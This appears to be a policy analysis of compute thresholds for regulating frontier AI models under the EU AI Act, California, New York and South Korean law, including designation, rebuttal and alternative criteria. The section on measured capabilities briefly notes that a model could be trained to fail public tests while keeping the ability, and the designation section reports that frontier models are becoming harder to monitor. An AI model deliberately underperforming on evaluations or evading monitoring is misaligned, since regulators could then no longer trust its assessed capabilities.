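Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons for a change. An architecture that needs less compute for the same result is an algorithmic improvement. "Shall" suggests a duty, but the Commission judges when a change is necessary.

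The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. After consulting experts from every member state, the Commission adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the act within three months and can extend that period by another three. If both say early that they won't object, the act takes effect sooner.

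Six months is quick for legislation, but AI can change considerably in that time. If efficiency doubles every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for the decade to 2023, it rises by a factor of 2^(6/8), or about 1.7, while the act is pending. At Epoch AI's best guess of ten times a year, it rises by a factor of 3.2.

The European Commission can change the compute threshold, and it says in its published answers to common questions that it could also add others. For example, it might set a lower compute threshold for models that reach a certain score on a benchmark. Removing compute from the Act altogether would probably take ordinary legislation, since a delegated act can change only non-essential parts of a law.

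The guidelines are easier to revise. They contain the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models, the counting rules and the one-third rule for modified models, so the Commission could correct most of the measurement failures on its own. It can't use the guidelines to change the 10^25 threshold.

California regularly reviews its AI definitions but has no quick way to change them. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must assess every year whether three definitions still reflect current technology, scientific literature and standards. The law firm calls this a "built-in mechanism" for revising them, but the department can only recommend changes. If the Legislature acted on the first recommendations during its 2027 session, the new definitions would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028.

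The yearly review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It doesn't cover "model weight", so it doesn't have to consider whether that term includes a memory that changes during use.

New York's act gives rulemaking power to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office could explain how to count the operations in a looped model, which both states' statutes leave open. But a rule normally can't override a number set by statute.

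South Korea's government revised its decree in July 2026 and kept the compute threshold. The act refers to cumulative training compute, so a decree can change the amount but can't substitute a different measure.

### Europe's unfinished review

The Commission has had the power to change the threshold since August 2024. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief member states in September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

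In February 2026 the review appeared on a list of the Commission's priorities for the year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal note seen by the news service MLex, adds that the Commission gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. It was unclear whether this ruled out new criteria in 2026. For new architectures, the criteria should take priority over the review. A higher compute threshold would keep pace with bigger training runs, but better criteria would help the Commission recognise a capable model that used little compute.

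Two months later the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it by June 2025.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, amended many parts of the AI Act but left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. It also amended Article 97, adding two new powers for the Commission and keeping the Commission's power over the threshold on the same terms.

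In November the Commission briefed member states on technological developments at a meeting of the AI Board, where they coordinate on the Act. The meeting summary in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, mentions no proposal to change the threshold. If the Commission adopted a delegated act in December 2026, it might not take effect until June 2027.

### Whether the threshold should go up or down

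Nearly everyone in this debate considers the threshold outdated, but there are reasons both to lower it and to raise it. Erben and colleagues explain that more efficient methods are a reason to lower it. Raising it could be justified because society may learn to cope with abilities that were once dangerous, and because a regulator can examine only a limited number of models.

They recommended 10^26 FLOP, arguing that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The higher threshold would suit a regulator with a small staff, but it would also make the rule worse at catching efficient designs. The hypothetical looped model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP is 20% below the current threshold and would be below the higher one by a factor of 12.5.

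The disagreement is about what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators mainly want to find the first models to reach a new scale, and so learn what is coming, or to cover every model with a certain level of capability. The first aim requires a threshold that rises with the largest training runs, and the second requires one that falls as efficiency improves. Erben and colleagues favour the first, with a threshold that covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and point out that the Commission can designate others individually.

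They also propose ways to keep the threshold current. Twice a year, the regulator could review how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much efficiency has risen. Evidence on efficiency is the hardest to get. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators might pay for ablation studies, in which researchers remove one change from a model's design and retrain it to see how much that change contributed. For a new architecture, such a study could show whether the efficiency gain was twofold or fiftyfold, provided the researchers could afford training runs large enough to reveal a gain that grows with scale.

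Another proposal is to set the threshold at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With xAI's Grok 4 at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. It would rise without official action as runs got bigger, but a company planning a run of 6 × 10^25 couldn't be sure whether the rule would apply, since a rival might announce a run large enough to raise the threshold above that level before the company finished. The formula would also rely on outsiders' estimates, and a model with an efficient architecture could still fall below the threshold.

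### Designation by the Commission

The European Commission's *Article 52* allows the Commission to designate a model as presenting systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise on the Act. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces in full. These criteria vary in how well they suit new architectures.

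| Criterion in Annex XIII | Effect of a different architecture |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Misleading: high for a mixture-of-experts model and low for a looped one, compared with the arithmetic they do |
| Quality or size of the data set | Little effect, except that the data keep growing if the model learns after release |
| Training compute, or estimated cost, time or energy | All tend to fall together when a design is more efficient |
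| Types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences | Little effect |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, tools and the ability to learn new tasks | Little effect if the tests allow enough passes, steps or memory |
| Reach in the EU market, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users | None |
| Number of registered end-users | None |

A recital calls for an overall assessment, so the European Commission can give little weight to a low parameter count if the test results are strong. The Commission says in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". The criterion on learning new tasks seems well suited to models that keep learning after release, although its drafters may have had ordinary fine-tuning in mind. The Commission can also update the criteria by delegated act. For example, it could specify that evaluators should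 assess a looped model at the highest number of passes users can choose.

For the looped model, the evidence would be fairly simple, because the Commission could show that the model matched the best ones on suitable tests. The AI Act doesn't require the Commission to wait until many people use the model, but without a notification, the Commission would probably learn of the model's abilities only after release.

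Erben and colleagues suggest a method that could help the Commission notice such models. It would compare each model's performance with its reported compute and investigate any model that performs unusually well for that amount. They intend this to catch providers that understate their compute, but it would also flag models with more efficient architectures, and an investigation would be useful in either case. The method requires a compute figure, which the AI Office can request for any general-purpose model.

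The AI Office can also get information from outsiders. According to Mätzler, it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models. Those companies may be the first outside the provider to discover that a small or cheap model is unexpectedly capable. The AI Office also follows technical changes. Uuk reports that when the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, it asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

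Designation still happens case by case, and the small evaluation unit also has to supervise models above the threshold. Designation could work well for one or two unusual models a year, but if an efficient design spread to dozens of companies, the Commission would need a new general threshold.

A designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation after six months, and then every six months if the Commission keeps it. Each request must give objective, detailed and new reasons. A provider might argue, for example, that newer models have overtaken its own.

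### Rebuttal by the provider

Rebuttal is meant for models that the compute threshold wrongly covers. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally doesn't present systemic risks, but the provider bears the burden of proof. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties for systemic risk continue to apply, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*.

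Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a new recurrent design, and the experiment fails: the model is no better than a transformer trained with 5 × 10^24. The company would have a good case, but it has to present its arguments with the notification. If that is due before training starts, the company would have no finished model to test and could only extrapolate from smaller ones.

The two procedures don't correct mistakes equally well. A company that faces unnecessary duties has a reason to collect evidence and file a rebuttal, but a company whose powerful model escapes the duties has no reason to draw attention to it. The Commission or someone else has to find the model. New architectures that save compute mostly cause this second kind of mistake.

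### How to choose a different criterion

A regulator could also rely less on training compute from the start. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, recommend starting from the purpose of a rule. If lawmakers want to spare start-ups, they can use company size. If they want to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, they can test for it. Bommasani and colleagues then consider three practical matters:

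- **Determination time** is the point at which someone can know the quantity. A rule about choosing training data is of little use if the developer learns only after release that the rule applies.
- **Measurability** depends on how hard the quantity is to measure and on whether people agree on a method.
- **External verifiability** means that someone other than the developer can check the result.

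Under California's statute, the Department of Technology must consider similar points in its yearly recommendations. These points also help to compare the main alternatives, although robustness to new architectures has to be assessed separately.

| Criterion | When it is known | Who can check it | If a new architecture needs less compute | An easy way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, by estimate | Data-centre operators, in part | Capable models fall below the threshold | Distil a larger model |
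| Company revenue | After the end of the year | Auditors | No direct effect | Develop the model in a separate company |
| Spending on AI research | From the budget, then from the accounts | Auditors | Small effect if companies reinvest the savings | Book the spending under another heading |
| Measured capabilities | After at least some training | Outside evaluators with access | No effect if the tests are thorough | Test with weak settings |
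| Inference compute per task | When someone uses the model | Whoever runs the model | Capable models fall below the threshold | Split the task into smaller requests |

### Company revenue and research spending

In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed entity-based regulation, in which rules for frontier AI apply to large developers rather than to individual models. The rules could apply, for example, to companies whose annual spending on AI research and development exceeds a threshold. The best argument for this approach is that a developer can't escape the rules by redesigning its model. If Google switched to a looped model trained with a tenth of its usual compute, the same rules would still apply. The approach also suits the many duties that concern the company as a whole, such as securing weights, protecting whistleblowers and controlling the internal use of unreleased models.

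A leading company's budget may also stay high after such a switch. Erben and colleagues note that AI companies have tended to use efficiency gains to build larger models.

The main objection is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic measures of company size for this reason, citing DeepSeek. They add that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be fairly small by measures such as headcount, while a huge company in another industry could come under the rules merely for experimenting with AI. Research spending avoids the problem with huge companies because it counts only work on AI, but it could still miss a small company with a dangerous model. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That figure leaves out salaries and earlier experiments, so a law would have to define carefully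 what counts as research spending.

California's $500 million revenue criterion is less suitable for this purpose. It counts affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid it through the simplest kind of corporate restructuring, but it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A start-up whose revenue grows from $50 million in 2027 to $2 billion in 2028 would not be a large developer until 2029. A laboratory that was funded by investors and sold nothing would never become one. The criterion also applies only to developers that exceed the compute threshold, so it can exempt a company from the stricter duties but can't extend them to one whose very efficient model falls below that threshold.

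### Measured capabilities

Capability tests match the purpose of safety rules most closely. A model that can help an amateur produce a pathogen is equally dangerous whether it is a dense transformer or a hybrid, and outside evaluators can repeat the tests. Bommasani and colleagues regard thresholds for risk evaluations as promising, but they ask which evaluations are trustworthy enough to carry legal consequences. They suggest that testing by government institutes and the thresholds in companies' own safety policies could help build agreement.

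The main difficulty with capability thresholds is that a developer can't know at the planning stage whether the finished model will exceed one, although it can test checkpoints during training. Duties that should apply before or during training, such as protecting the weights from theft, would therefore start late.

A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could also test its model in a way that understates its ability. With a looped model, the number of passes run during the test could alone decide the model's legal status, so a rule would have to specify the effort allowed, the tools and the number of attempts. If the test questions were public, a developer could train the model to fail them without losing the underlying ability.

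Who decides whether a model has reached the threshold also matters. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on an earlier AI rule in New York, where companies judged for themselves whether they were covered and few appeared to comply. Europe's general standard of high-impact capabilities has a similar weakness when a model is below the compute threshold. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding European duties depend on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

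### Inference compute

Bommasani and colleagues argue against using training compute alone, partly because computation is shifting from training to inference. A threshold for inference compute would address this. It would have to apply to the computation a provider allows for one task, since the total across all customers mostly measures popularity. The same rule could then cover extra passes in a looped model, long chains of reasoning and repeated attempts.

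Such a limit would be easy to avoid. If the rule applied at 10^18 operations per task, a customer who needed a thousand attempts of 2 × 10^15 operations each, or 2 × 10^18 in total, could send them as separate requests, and the provider might not know that they belonged together. If the developer had published the weights, customers could run the model on their own machines, and the developer would have no record of their use.

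An inference threshold also has the same weakness as a training threshold, because a more efficient architecture needs fewer operations to give an equally good answer. A mixture-of-experts model could fall below a limit that an equally capable dense model exceeded. Inference compute is more useful for deciding when to test a known model again, as in the EU's Code of Practice. A tenfold increase in a model's inference compute is informative whatever its architecture, because the model is compared with its own earlier results.

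### Combining several criteria

No single criterion does well in every column of the table, and Bommasani and colleagues doubt that one metric could suit every purpose. Like Heim and Koessler, they would use training compute only as an initial filter, if at all. They also want lawmakers to provide a way to replace the metric as well as update its threshold value. Among existing laws, Europe's comes closest to this, since it has a compute threshold, several criteria for designation and a scientific panel that can raise an alert.

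The effect of combining criteria depends on whether a model has to meet all of them or only one. Suppose two independent tests each identify 80% of the models that deserve attention and wrongly include 10% of the others.

| Rule | Models correctly included | Other models wrongly included |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests required | 64% | 1% |
| Either test is enough | 96% | 19% |

South Korea's rule applies only when all its conditions are met, so adding conditions about technology and impact made it narrower. California's stricter duties also require both high compute and high revenue. These designs limit the burden on companies, but if a new architecture keeps a model below the compute threshold, the rule does not cover that model even if it meets the other conditions. In Europe, either high compute or designation is enough for the rule to apply, and rebuttal can remove some of the models that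 the threshold wrongly includes.

The calculation assumes that the tests fail independently. Tests based on training compute, training cost and energy use tend to fail together, because a design that halves the arithmetic will usually reduce all three. A rule that applies when a model meets any one of these thresholds might therefore still miss an efficient model. Compute and spending on AI research are a better pair, since a large company's research budget can stay high after its training runs become cheaper. Neither would catch a small company with a very efficient model, so finding it would take capability tests or an alert from someone who has used the model.
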